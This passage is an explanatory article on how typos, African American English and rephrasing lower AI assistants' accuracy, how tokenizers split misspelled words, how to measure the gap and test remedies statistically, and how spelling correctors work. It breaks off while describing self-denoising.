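# Making AI assistants robust to typos, dialect and rephrasing

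## Noise, dialect and rephrasing, and where each remedy acts

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that reply to a written message one fragment of text at a time. Two people who want the same thing rarely type the same message, because they make different typos, speak different dialects and choose different words. An assistant is robust to this variation if it answers every version equally well. Current assistants are only partly robust. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, found that almost every model they tested solved fewer problems posed in African American English (AAE) than in standard English. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found the same with models as recent as GPT-5.5.

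Here is one request in four versions. The right answer is 24 hours every time.

| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Clean | My doctor usually works six hours on Saturdays and doesn't take any breaks. How many hours does she work in four Saturdays? |
| With typos | My doctro usualy works six huors on Saturdays and doesnt take any breaks. How many hours dose she work in four Saturdays? |
| In AAE | My doctor be working six hours on Saturdays and don't take no breaks. How many hours she work in four Saturdays? |
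| Rephrased | Every Saturday my doctor normally puts in six hours without a break. What does that come to over four Saturdays? |

### Three kinds of variation

The second message contains input noise, meaning slips the writer would fix if they noticed them. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) reports that linguists distinguish errors, which come from not knowing the norm, from mistakes, which come from tiredness or carelessness. Both count as noise here because the writer was aiming for the standard form. Computing researchers often use "noise" more loosely for any non-standard spelling, including those nobody wants fixed, such as a "wow" with a dozen extra letters for emphasis.

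The AAE message contains no errors. AAE is a dialect, a variety of English with its own grammar, and Lin and colleagues put its speakers at around 33 million worldwide. In the example, "be working" marks a habit, so the sentence doesn't need "usually". For something happening now, a speaker would say "she working". A program that "corrects" *be working* to *is working* therefore changes the meaning from what the doctor regularly does to what she is doing now. "Don't take no breaks" uses two negative words to express one negation, as standard Spanish does.

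Rephrasing means choosing among wordings that are all standard. "Puts in six hours" contains no error, so a spelling corrector has nothing to fix. Any remedy has to make the model respond the same way to wordings that differ throughout.

The text of a message does not always show which kind of variation it contains. "She work" is regular grammar from an AAE speaker but a dropped letter from a hurried writer of standard English. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), a test collection for comparing how models split up text, classes typos as noise, faulty subject-verb agreement as a grammatical error, and both dialects and equivalent expressions as linguistic variety. These categories work for a test set because its makers know why they altered each sentence, whereas a deployed assistant has only the text and must guess the reason for the variation.

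### How a typo breaks a word into pieces

Before a language model processes a message, a separate program called the tokenizer normally cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and gives each token a number. The model uses that number to look up a vector, a long list of values learned in training, and works with the vector instead of the letters.

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes byte-pair encoding, the type of tokenizer most current models use. To build its vocabulary, the algorithm splits a large body of text into bytes (for English, roughly letters), then repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. To tokenize a new message, it splits the message into bytes and applies the merges in the order it learned them. As a result, common words become single tokens, while rare strings stay in pieces.

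Altıntaş and colleagues show what several tokenizers do with "doctor" and "doctro". With the GPT-4o tokenizer the process runs roughly like this:

1. For "doctor", the merges run all the way to the end, and the word becomes one token.
2. For "doctro", the first four letters are the same, so the merges that build "doct" still apply.
3. The merges that would complete the word need an "o" and then an "r". The tokenizer finds them the other way round and joins them into "ro".
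4. The vocabulary has no merge for "doct" plus "ro", so the process stops there. The model receives two numbers, and neither is the number for "doctor".

Tokenizers split the misspelling "doctro" differently. Llama-3.2's tokenizer produces "do", "ct" and "ro", while that of mBERT, an older multilingual model, produces "doc" and "tro". A byte-level model, which processes the raw letters, gets the same six symbols as for "doctor", with the last two swapped.

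The pieces are a problem partly because the model has had little training on some of them. *LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines tokens that were frequent while the tokenizer's vocabulary was being built but that later merges absorbed into longer tokens. "Includ" and "delet" are examples from the Qwen models. Once "include" and "including" have their own tokens, "includ" hardly ever appears alone. In some widely used tokenizers, about 10% of tokens are leftovers like these. Their vectors get little training because they rarely occur in training text, and misspellings are one of the few things that produce them.

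*Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) adds that models generally do better on inputs where every word is a single token than on inputs where at least one word is split. This doesn't establish that splitting causes the difference, because split words also tend to be rare, and rare words may be harder for other reasons. Typos can also cause errors without splitting a word. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in "the number of days in a week", 6 of their 14 models got it wrong, although both words are single tokens. "Dose" for "does" in the table above is the same kind of typo.

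Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that random character errors changed the token sequence six to seven times as much as missing words did at the same noise rate. They either replaced each character with a random one with probability 0.1 or deleted each word with probability 0.1. They then counted the token insertions, deletions and substitutions separating the clean sequence from the noisy one, and divided by the clean length. Character noise gave a distance of 0.71 with the GPT-2 tokenizer, 0.66 with Qwen2.5's and 0.69 with Llama's, while word deletion gave 0.11 with all three.

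Much of that ratio comes from comparing character edits and word deletions at the same rate. A single character edit moved 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and a single deleted word moved 1.0 to 1.7, a difference of two or three times. Much of the rest arises because text has more letters than words. If each letter has a 10% chance of being wrong, about 41% of five-letter words contain at least one wrong letter, while word deletion affects only 10% of words. Spacing also matters. When Tao and colleagues kept the amount of corruption fixed but grouped it into runs of twelve characters, the distance fell from 0.73 to 0.36. One wrong letter in ten is also heavy damage compared with ordinary typing.

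Token distance is also a poor measure of harm. In the same study, deleting a word shifted the model's internal representation of the sentence about three times as far as a character edit did at equal token distance. This makes sense because deletion removes the word's content, while a misspelling usually leaves enough letters to guess the word. The study did not test paraphrase, so the figures don't directly measure the effect of rephrasing.

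They explain little about dialect either. Dialect spellings sometimes split ("buildin'" can become three tokens where "building" is one), but Yang found that AAE text needs only about 0.07 more tokens per word than its standard counterpart, and that forcing models to read both versions letter by letter did not remove the accuracy gap. Nearly every word of the AAE message above is a familiar token, so any failure there arises after tokenization, from what the model has learned.

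### Why much of the meaning survives

Models can usually handle a typo like "doctro" despite the unusual tokens it produces. Zheng and colleagues tested how far models depend on the usual token boundaries by splitting correctly spelled text in ways the tokenizer never would, which they call non-canonical tokenizations. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept on average 93.4% of its normal score when the splits were random and 90.8% when every letter was its own token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct only 73.1% and 62.0%.

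All three are instruction-tuned models. Their developers first pretrained them to predict the next token in a vast body of text, then trained them on pairs of instructions and good responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues gave letter-by-letter prompts to models saved at successive stages of this process. Models that had only been pretrained produced garbled text, with words like "Yoou" and "haviin". Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, before any later training stages.

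The pretrained models could recognise the words. When asked to repeat a word split in an unusual way, a pretrained Llama model succeeded 90.8% of the time and its instruction-tuned version 92.0%. But neither could reliably tell an unusually split word from a misspelled one (48.2% and 55.8%, where guessing gives 50%). Zheng and colleagues suggest that both models treat the unusual splits as misspellings. A pretrained model then keeps misspelling because it continues a text in the style in which it began, whereas an instruction-tuned model has learned that the reply is a separate turn, written fluently whatever the request looks like. The researchers' ablations fit this explanation. When they repeated the fine-tuning on a small Llama model without marking where the instruction ends and the response begins, the share of correctly spelled words in its output fell from 0.786 to 0.07.

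Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, followed OLMo-2-7B through its training and found a more gradual change. During pretraining, unusual cuts and typos both displaced the model's internal state less and less in every plotted layer except the last. On a programming benchmark, success with unusual cuts rose slowly through pretraining and then jumped at supervised fine-tuning. Success with normal cuts jumped at the same point, so some of that jump came from the model getting better at the task.

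*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model gets from letters back to words, using its activations, the intermediate values it computes layer by layer as it processes a message. The researchers fed three models text one letter at a time and could decode between 51% and 97% of the original whole-word tokens from the activations at the best layer. Erasing the recovered words from the early layers onward cut accuracy substantially, while erasing them only in late layers had little effect. The model evidently combines the letters of each word in its early layers and uses the result in later ones. Some models do this much better than others. When reading letter by letter, Gemma-2-9B lost under 8 points on each of four question sets, and Llama-3.2-3B lost more than 30 on each.

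Most of this evidence comes from correctly spelled text. Real typos remove or change some letters, so the retention figures above are probably higher than the same models would achieve on equally fragmented misspellings.

### Where each remedy acts

A message passes from the keyboard to the tokenizer and then through the layers of the model, which produces a reply. Remedies act at five points along this path.

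| Place | What the remedy changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The characters, before the tokenizer cuts them | Spelling correction; normalization; translating dialect into standard English |
| Prompt | What the model reads in addition to the message, or instead of it | Rewrite-then-answer, in which a model restates the message and then answers the restatement; a note that the message may contain typos |
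| Weights | The values the model learned in training | Fine-tuning on noisy text, on many wordings or on dialect |
| Internal activations | The values computed for one particular message | Pulling the activations for "doctro" towards those for "doctor" |
| Architecture | How the model takes text in | Byte-level models; token vectors that include spelling |

Spelling correction and normalization, both in the first row, are easy to confuse. Sperduti and Moreo describe spelling correction as mainly for unintentional typos, and normalization as converting any unconventional form, including slang, into the standard one. They warn that normalization can remove dialect traits.

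Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. For each example, the training program compares the model's predictions with the desired response and adjusts the weights slightly to make that response more probable. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of memory for a large model and can damage abilities the examples do not exercise.

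LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, fine-tunes a model by training far fewer values. It freezes the original weights, trains a pair of thin matrices for each chosen weight matrix, and adds the product of the pair to the original. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million values, while two thin matrices of 4,096 by 16 hold about 131,000 in total, less than 1% as many. When Tao and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with matrices of this width, they trained about 0.5% of its parameters. The added matrices can be stored in a separate file, so one base model can be used with several sets of them, such as one per dialect.

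Changes to the architecture usually have to be made before training. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, average each token's vector with a second one computed from the token's first 16 bytes, so that tokens with similar spellings start out with related vectors. They train their models from scratch with these embeddings. Sun and colleagues propose a lighter change that can be applied to a trained model, which is to remove the leftover tokens from the vocabulary so that the tokenizer splits misspelled words differently.

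Who can apply a remedy also depends on where it acts. Anyone who sends messages to a commercial assistant can edit the text or the prompt. Changing activations or architecture requires access to the model itself, as does fine-tuning, unless the provider offers it as a service. Where a remedy acts also matters to dialect speakers, because text correction and rewriting alter what they wrote, while the other three remedies change the model and leave the message alone.

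## Measuring the gap and testing a remedy

The same experiment can judge any remedy, wherever it acts between the keyboard and the reply. It needs a set of requests in two versions, one clean and one containing typos, dialect or different wording, and it runs in this order:

1. Build the pairs.
2. Check that both versions of each request still have the same right answer.
3. Run the unmodified assistant on both versions.
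4. Run the assistant with the remedy on both versions, keeping every other setting the same.
5. Compare the answers pair by pair, and test whether the differences could be luck.

Testers also have to run the remedy on the clean versions to check whether it helps people who make typos but makes answers worse for everyone else.

### Building the pairs

Typos are the easiest variation to generate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built MulTypo, a program that imitates human typing errors. It picks words at random, favouring longer ones, and in each it replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds a letter, drops a letter, or swaps two letters that a touch typist would type with different hands. It leaves digits and number words alone, because turning 15 into 16 would change the question.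 On average, readers judged 10 out of 15 English sentences with these typos natural, compared with about 5 out of 15 when the typos ignored the keyboard layout.

The choice of typos strongly affects the result. With typos in 70% of words, the model Gemma-3-4B scored 38.8 on a set of maths problems when MulTypo made the typos, 16.4 when the researchers took them from Wikipedia's edit history, and 12.0 when they generated them without regard to keyboard layout. The Wikipedia collection also includes some word swaps, which explains part of the difference. With typos in 10% of words, the scores were closer, at 53.8, 53.3 and 46.9 respectively.

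Rewriting prompts in a dialect takes people who speak it, so Lin and colleagues had thirteen AAE speakers write their test set, ReDial. The speakers rewrote 1,216 problems from seven existing benchmarks: 314 coding tasks, 300 maths word problems, 362 logic questions and 240 planning problems about how quickly someone can finish a set of steps when some can run in parallel. They were told to leave numbers, units, names and code unchanged. A second speaker checked that each rewrite sounded natural, and people who don't speak AAE checked that it kept the essential information. GPT-4o then flagged doubtful pairs of originals and rewrites for a person to inspect.

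### Checking that the meaning survives

If a rewrite changes the right answer, the tester blames the assistant for the rewriter's mistake. If 5% of the rewrites have this fault, up to 5 percentage points of the measured gap are spurious, and no remedy can legitimately close them.

In *FLUKE*, a robustness test, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) checked the classification tasks strictly. Annotators labelled each altered item without knowing the original's label, and the researchers threw out items that left annotators unsure. In *Out of Style*, a study of assistants that search before answering, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) discarded rewrites that an embedding model scored as too different from the original. Two people then checked a sample of 250, and 94.67% kept the original answer. That check was lenient about names, which may be the most important part of a search query. The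 annotators' rules allowed up to two changed characters in a name, and one printed example turns the ship HMS Blankney into "HMS Blankey".

Even ReDial contains some errors. One printed rewrite has the typo "tehn", so a little of the measured dialect gap may come from typos rather than dialect. Lin and colleagues quote another rewrite as an example of GPT-4o's faulty reasoning. In it, a man sells 4 fewer boxes of apple pie on Saturday than on Sunday, and then on Sunday sells "15 more boxes of apple pie". Taken literally, these statements conflict, and GPT-4o got stuck on the contradiction, as a human reader might have.

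### The gap, the share closed and the clean cost

Each of the four runs gives one accuracy. In the table, C is accuracy on clean inputs and V is accuracy on varied inputs. The subscript 0 marks the unmodified assistant and 1 marks the assistant with the remedy.

| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Gap before the remedy | C₀ − V₀ |
| Gap after the remedy | C₁ − V₁ |
| Share of the gap closed | 1 − (C₁ − V₁) / (C₀ − V₀) |
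| Clean cost | C₀ − C₁ |

Subtracting the gap after from the gap before and rearranging gives:

reduction in the gap = (V₁ − V₀) + (C₀ − C₁)

The first bracket is the gain in accuracy on varied inputs, and the second is the loss in accuracy on clean inputs. The gap can therefore shrink because clean accuracy fell. If a remedy lowers clean accuracy from 0.90 to 0.80 and leaves varied accuracy at 0.80, it closes 100% of the gap without improving accuracy on either kind of input.

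Cao and colleagues found a milder case with HyDE, a technique in which a language model drafts an imaginary answer and the search engine looks for documents that resemble it. HyDE improved retrieval by 2.61% on average on rewritten questions, excluding those machine-translated into another language and back, but worsened it by 5.43% on the original questions. So about two-thirds or more of the narrowing in the gap came from worse results on the original questions.

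The share of the gap that a remedy closes also becomes erratic when the starting gap is small. Llama-3-8B solved 48.9% of ReDial in standard English and 48.0% in AAE, a gap of about 11 problems. A remedy that gained five AAE problems by chance would appear to close nearly half the gap. The small gap also doesn't mean that AAE speakers get good service, because the model failed more than half the problems in both versions.

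### A worked example from ReDial

Lin and colleagues ran most of their models twice, once with the plain problem and once with an added instruction to think step by step. The results below show how well that instruction works as a remedy. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Model and prompt | Solved in standard English | Solved in AAE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain | 1,012 (0.832) | 871 (0.716) | 141 (0.116) |
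| GPT-4o, step by step | 1,005 (0.826) | 953 (0.784) | 52 (0.043) |
| GPT-4, plain | 825 (0.678) | 744 (0.612) | 81 (0.067) |
| GPT-4, step by step | 858 (0.706) | 718 (0.590) | 140 (0.115) |

The instruction closed 63% of GPT-4o's gap, cutting it by 89 problems out of 141. The result is close to what a tester would hope for, since GPT-4o solved 82 more problems in AAE and only 7 fewer in the clean version, a drop of 0.6 points in clean accuracy.

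The net improvement came entirely from the 240 planning problems, where the gap fell from 113 to 24. On the other 976 problems, the gap was 28 both before and after. The 63% reduction is therefore a poor guide to how much the instruction would help an assistant that rarely gets planning questions.

On GPT-4, the same instruction widened the gap by about 73%. The model solved 33 more problems in standard English and 26 fewer in AAE. Testers therefore can't assume that a result on one model holds for another, even when both come from the same company. Another prompt, which told models to restate the problem in standard English before answering, also left a gap.

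### Testing the paired difference

An assistant may score 2 points lower on varied inputs just by chance. Because every request appears in both versions, a tester can check this with McNemar's test, which ignores pairs where both answers are right or both are wrong. It compares the number of pairs the assistant got right only in the clean version with the number it got right only in the varied version. If the variation made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to fall in either group. The p-value is the chance, in that case, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

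Suppose two assistants each lose 10 correct answers overall on a set of 500 pairs. The first got 12 pairs right only in the clean version and 2 only in the varied version. Fourteen coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 1.3% of the time, so the loss is probably real. The second assistant's counts are 55 and 45, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven 37% of the time. But the second assistant is still erratic, because it changed from right to wrong, or the reverse, on 20% of the requests. Otmakhova and colleagues report this rate of change, counting improvements as well as losses, because they consider a model brittle if its answer depends on wording, even when the change is an improvement.

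McNemar's test works equally well for comparing the assistant with and without a remedy on the same inputs. Lin and colleagues do not report how many of GPT-4o's answers step-by-step prompting changed, but the totals set limits. GPT-4o got 345 AAE problems wrong with the plain prompt and 263 wrong with the added instruction. At most, 345 answers went from wrong to right and 263 from right to wrong. Even that split, the least favorable to the remedy, gives a p-value of about 0.001, so the gain on AAE is statistically significant. The loss of 7 problems on the clean versions would be significant only if no more than nine answers changed in total, which is unlikely in a set of this size.

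Testing whether the gap changed takes a different method because each request has four answers. One option is the paired bootstrap, which Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) used in *Lost in the Request* for AI agents that handle email. The tester draws a new set of requests at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recomputes the change in the gap. After doing this 10,000 times, the tester takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

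Chance can distort the results in two other ways. Models can answer the same message differently on different runs, so Lin and colleagues turned off sampling randomness, and Chen and colleagues averaged three runs for each agent task. A tester who makes 40 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold should also expect about two false alarms. The Holm correction used for ReDial limits these by setting stricter thresholds. With 25 comparisons, for example, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/25, or 0.002, the next below 0.05/24, and so on until one misses its threshold.

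### How much typos cost

Zhao and colleagues ran MulTypo on 18 open models with roughly 1 to 13 billion parameters, in 12 languages. With typos in 10% of words, the instruction-tuned models lost between 3.7% and 9.9% of their score on typo-free text, averaged over tasks and languages. These losses are relative. For the largest Gemma model, 3.7% of the score is about 2.3 points. Larger models were more robust to typos in the Gemma and OLMo families, but not consistently in Qwen.

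Typos lowered scores less in English than in most other languages. On English inputs, Qwen models' scores fell from 62.3 to 58.8 and OLMo models' from 57.5 to 55.8, while Gemma models' scores rose slightly. On Bengali inputs, Qwen's scores fell from 38.3 to 31.6. The effect also depended on the task. Qwen's judgements about whether one sentence follows from another hardly changed at a 10% typo rate, but its accuracy on maths problems dropped from about 40 to about 27 when 70% of words had typos.

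Instruction-tuned models often lost as much performance as their pretrained versions, or more. Zheng and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning helps models cope with odd token boundaries, but their text was spelled correctly, and the benefit apparently does not extend very far to real misspellings. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not reduce the loss either.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, tested more recent models and combined MulTypo with a program that rewrites text as a beginner in English might write it. The program follows habits typical of people with a particular first language. These are percentages correct on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge:

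| Input | ChatGPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.7 | 83.6 | 69.2 |
| Typos in 10% of words | 84.9 | 81.6 | 68.6 |
| Typos in 70% of words | 80.8 | 77.3 | 62.6 |
| Beginner's English, French speaker | 73.7 | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| Beginner's English, Arabic speaker | 68.8 | 65.9 | 55.3 |
| Arabic speaker, plus typos in 70% of words | 64.1 | 61.9 | 49.5 |

(The study also covers Llama-3-8B. Its clean score is identical to Qwen's and then falls by 10.5 points at the lightest typo rate, which looks like a copying error.)

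At a realistic typo rate, the strongest model lost less than a point. It lost 12 to 17 points on the beginner's English, but that figure probably overstates the assistant's weakness. Liu and colleagues relied on the rewriting program to keep the meaning and report no check of their own, and an academic exam question may lose its meaning when rewritten in a beginner's vocabulary. Every model did best on the French version and worst on the Arabic or Spanish one, a pattern that would also appear if some rewrites had lost more information than others.

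ChatGPT-5.2's losses from the two changes roughly add up. Its accuracy fell by 16.9 points with the Arabic version alone, 4.9 with heavy typos alone, and 21.6 with both together. The paper's text describes this model's combined loss as much smaller than the sum, but the accuracies above don't show that.

Typos did far more harm on IFEval, a test of whether a reply obeys explicit constraints. ChatGPT-5.2's score fell from 0.784 to 0.529 with typos in 70% of words, and to 0.643 with beginner's English. One likely reason is that a typo can corrupt the constraint itself, such as a word that the reply must contain. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the task instructions unchanged.

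Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, report more reassuring results, but they count any relative loss under 5% as "stable", which would include a loss like the largest Gemma model's. They altered health-related texts by adding typos, substituting homophones such as "heel" for "heal", and deleting words. They then tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a small biomedical classifier. They report that performance was stable or better in 151 of 270 cases, but this total counts each experimental setting three or four times, once per performance measure. Of the 72 distinct settings, 40 were stable or better.

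The breakdown by type of damage is more useful. None of the 24 settings with typos or the 24 with homophones lost more than half its original performance, but four of the 24 with deleted words did. This fits Tao and colleagues' finding that a deleted word disturbs a model's internal representation more than a misspelled one does. Deletions also limit what any remedy can achieve, since a corrector can repair "diabtes" but cannot determine which word is missing.

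Some of the improvements were accidental. In one case, the model had labelled an abstract on gallbladder cancer as being about tumours, but the expected label was digestive disease. When the researchers altered key terms such as "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model gave the expected label. This counts as a gain in accuracy, but it would be undesirable in a clinic.

### How much dialect costs

On ReDial, accuracy averaged over 13 models fell from 0.597 in standard English to 0.529 in AAE with plain prompts. GPT-4o had the widest gap, at 0.116. The gap was 0.055 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.026 for o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant for every model except Llama-3-8B. Planning problems had the largest average gap, at 0.090, while the other three problem types ranged from 0.058 to 0.069.

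An obvious explanation is that AAE is less familiar to the models. Lin and colleagues tested this using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. For Llama-3.1-70B, the average perplexity was 9.4 on the standard English problems and 17.5 on the AAE versions.

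The researchers then added errors to the standard English problems by changing, deleting and inserting characters and words until the text was about as hard to predict as the AAE, as measured by perplexity. The two larger of the three models in this experiment, Llama-3.1-70B and Phi-3-Medium, still did worse on AAE than on the altered standard English, so unfamiliarity did not fully explain their lower accuracy.

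Perplexity is an average, so this comparison can't show which part of a sentence causes the trouble. A misspelled filler word and an unfamiliar way of comparing two quantities might raise it by the same amount, but only the second affects the answer. GPT-4o's mistakes on AAE maths problems often involved comparisons and quantities. A model that passes a typo test may still fail AAE speakers, so a tester has to measure robustness to typos and to AAE separately.

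Artificial dialect is not an adequate substitute for human rewrites either. Lin and colleagues applied published grammar rules to make standard English resemble AAE, at five densities from no dialect features to every possible one. For most of the five models they tested, accuracy fell as the density rose, but even at full density it generally fell much less than with the human rewrites. Phi-3-Mini was the exception.

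The rules don't capture how people phrase things. An AAE speaker may write "wrap it up" where the standard version of a problem uses "encode" to request an answer in a certain format. The word "up" was one of the five features that best distinguished the AAE versions from the standard ones, although few lists of AAE grammar would include it. Human rewriters may also have made the problems chattier than their own everyday requests, so some of the difference could come from style.

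Lin and colleagues ran their experiments in late 2024. When Yang reran a modified ReDial on newer models, every family and size still showed a gap. Chen and colleagues found that gpt-5.6-terra, a 2026 model, also did worse on other varieties of English. On 400 questions about an email archive, its accuracy was 92.8% with the original wording and fell by 3.9 points with Indian English, 2.7 each with Nigerian and Black South African English, and 2.6 with Singapore English. When it acted as an agent in 50 conversations that required calls to software tools, its success rate fell from 52.7% by 14.7 points with Indian English but did not fall with Black South African English.

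These figures could err in either direction. The researchers produced the dialects by rule, which probably understates the loss, but they applied every documented feature at full density, which may overstate it because few people write emails that way. They also did not correct their p-values for the 42 comparisons, so the smaller losses are less certain than they look. The results still give no reason to expect stronger models to solve the problem on their own. Of the three models tested, gpt-5.6-terra had the highest clean scores, yet dialect significantly hurt it in 6 of 8 comparisons, while Kimi-K2.6 had no significant losses.

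### When the loss comes from the search step

Many assistants look up documents before they answer, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. Rewording a question can then worsen the search results before the language model starts on the answer. Cao and colleagues had a model rewrite questions in a more casual style ("Hey, do you happen to know who wrote..."). With one search system, on questions from Bing users, a measure of how well the top five results covered the answer was 40% lower than for the original questions. Casual wording made hardly any difference when language models answered from memory, without searching. Across all the types of rewriting, on a question set called PopQA, models that searched lost 22.53% of their accuracy, compared with 10.78% for models that answered from memory.

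Fine-tuning the language model would therefore be the wrong remedy for much of this loss. Chen and colleagues traced where the loss arose by recording whether the right email appeared among the top five search results, separately from whether the answer was correct. With a keyword search engine, padding a request with chatter lowered retrieval by 28 points and accuracy by 26. With a search engine that uses learned word weights, the padding barely affected retrieval and lowered accuracy by only 3 points. Dialect, with the same search engine, lowered retrieval by 0.9 points and accuracy by 3.0, so most of that loss arose after the search.

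Casual wording did not significantly lower gpt-5.6-terra's scores on any of the three benchmarks. Indirect requests, in which the writer hints at what they want, lowered its scores on all three, and its success in the tool-use conversations fell by 22.4 points. The agent mostly failed by leaving out required actions. A tester who counts only harmful or unwanted actions would miss these omissions.

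Some assistants decide whether to search, and rewording a question can change that decision too. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, had people rewrite questions in their own words, which flipped the decision for up to 55% of questions. In one test on questions that need several facts, QwQ-32B's accuracy was 59.2% on the original questions, 45.8% with spelling errors and 43.4% on the human rewrites. The human rewrites covered only 100 of that benchmark's 500 questions, so the last two figures are only roughly comparable. On six tasks without a search step, Otmakhova and colleagues similarly found that fluent changes of syntax and style generally disrupted models' performance more than wrong letters did.

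The scoring method can also create a gap. When Cao and colleagues made questions more polite, the share of replies that matched the reference answer word for word fell by 44.57% on one dataset. The share that contained it anywhere fell by only about 5%, because the models had mostly become wordier. An average over all the wordings in a rephrasing test can also hide a wide spread between the best and the worst, which matters because every wording is legitimate.

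### An acceptance test

A remedy passes for one kind of variation, on one model, if it meets these conditions:

1. The test pairs contain that kind of variation, and people have confirmed that the right answer is unchanged. For dialect, speakers wrote or approved the rewrites.
2. The tester reports all four accuracies, broken down by task, and not just the share of the gap closed.
3. Accuracy on the varied inputs rises, and McNemar's test, corrected for the number of comparisons, shows that the rise is unlikely to be luck.
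4. The whole 95% confidence interval for the clean cost lies below a limit chosen in advance. One point is a reasonable limit for a general assistant.
5. The tester reports the extra tokens, delay and training that the remedy requires.

Checking the limit on accuracy lost on clean requests takes the most data. If a remedy changes whether the answer is right on a fraction f of n clean requests, the confidence interval extends roughly 1.96 × √(f/n) either side of the estimate. With ReDial's 1,216 problems and 5% of answers changing, that is 1.3 points. GPT-4o's estimated loss of 0.6 points could then be anything from a small gain to a loss of nearly 2 points, so step-by-step prompting would not pass. Narrowing the interval to 1 point either side would take about 1,900 problems, and showing that a loss of 0.6 points is below 1 point would take about 12,000.

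## Correcting spelling before the model reads the message

A spelling corrector is the easiest remedy to add to an existing assistant. A separate program reads the message, replaces the words it flags as misspelled and passes the result to the tokenizer. If every replacement is right, the model receives the same tokens as for the clean message and the accuracy gap disappears. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026). When they restored the original tokens of every damaged word in a set of maths problems, accuracy returned to the clean level on all four models. But a real corrector doesn't have the original words and has to infer them.

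### How a corrector chooses a word

A typical corrector works in three steps:

1. It lists candidates, namely the typed word itself and any known words within one or two edits of it. An edit adds, drops or replaces a letter, and many programs also count swapping two neighbours as one edit.
2. It scores each candidate by how likely a person who meant that word would be to type these letters, and by how well the word fits the sentence.
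3. It replaces the typed word if another candidate scores far enough ahead, and otherwise leaves it alone.

The score is a product of two probabilities:

score(c) = P(typed letters | the writer meant c) × P(c | the surrounding words)

Take the message "I got a letter form my landlord". The probabilities here are invented for illustration.

| Candidate | Chance of typing "form" when meaning this word | Chance of this word in this place | Score |
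|---|---|---|---|
| form | 0.98 | 0.00001 | 0.0000098 |
| from | 0.002 | 0.3 | 0.0006 |
| farm | 0.0005 | 0.000001 | 0.0000000005 |

"From" gets about 98% of the total, so the corrector replaces the word. In "Please sign the form my landlord sent", the context favours "form" and the corrector should do nothing.

Dictionary correctors simplify this procedure. They flag only words missing from a list, and some then pick the most frequent word with a similar spelling, without using the rest of the sentence. They are fast and need almost no computing power, but they never flag "form" in the first message, because it is a word.

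Trained lexical normalizers are language models that process whole sentences and are fine-tuned on pairs of noisy and clean text. Wali and Nisioi (2025), in *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts*, built over 400,000 such pairs for Hausa, a West African language with about 80 million speakers, by adding errors to clean sentences until they resembled the errors in Hausa tweets. The noisy test text needed about 50 word edits per 100 words to match the original. A small translation model trained on the pairs reduced this to 8, while a prompted GPT-5.1 reduced it to 27. The comparison is biased toward the trained model because the same program generated the errors for training and testing.

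A general language model needs no special training to correct spelling, but it tends to edit too much, so prompts for it mostly restrict what it may change. The prompt in *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (2026) includes instructions to change as little as possible and to keep proper names and correctly spelled foreign words. A prompt for Chinese in *RAIR* (2025) also requires the output to be as long as the input, and identical to it if there is no error. This kind of correction is slower, because the model has to write out the whole message again.

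### What correction recovers

In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) compared correction with several other remedies on two models, Llama 3 8B and the smaller Flan-T5 Large. The models had to decide whether a sentence was grammatical, whether a passage contained the answer to a question, and whether a film review was positive. The researchers damaged only the instruction, a fixed template such as "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text", and not the text the model had to judge. A program searched for the most harmful changes, either altering letters ("clahsify") or replacing words with loose synonyms ("Estimating the emotion").

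In self-denoising, the model receives a damaged instruction and a request to restore it. The prompt includes three worked examples and a list of words to leave alone, such as the answer labels. The iterative version feeds the output back in until it stops changing or five rounds have passed. Agrawal and colleagues also fine-tuned the models for this task with LoRA, on 2,882 pairs.

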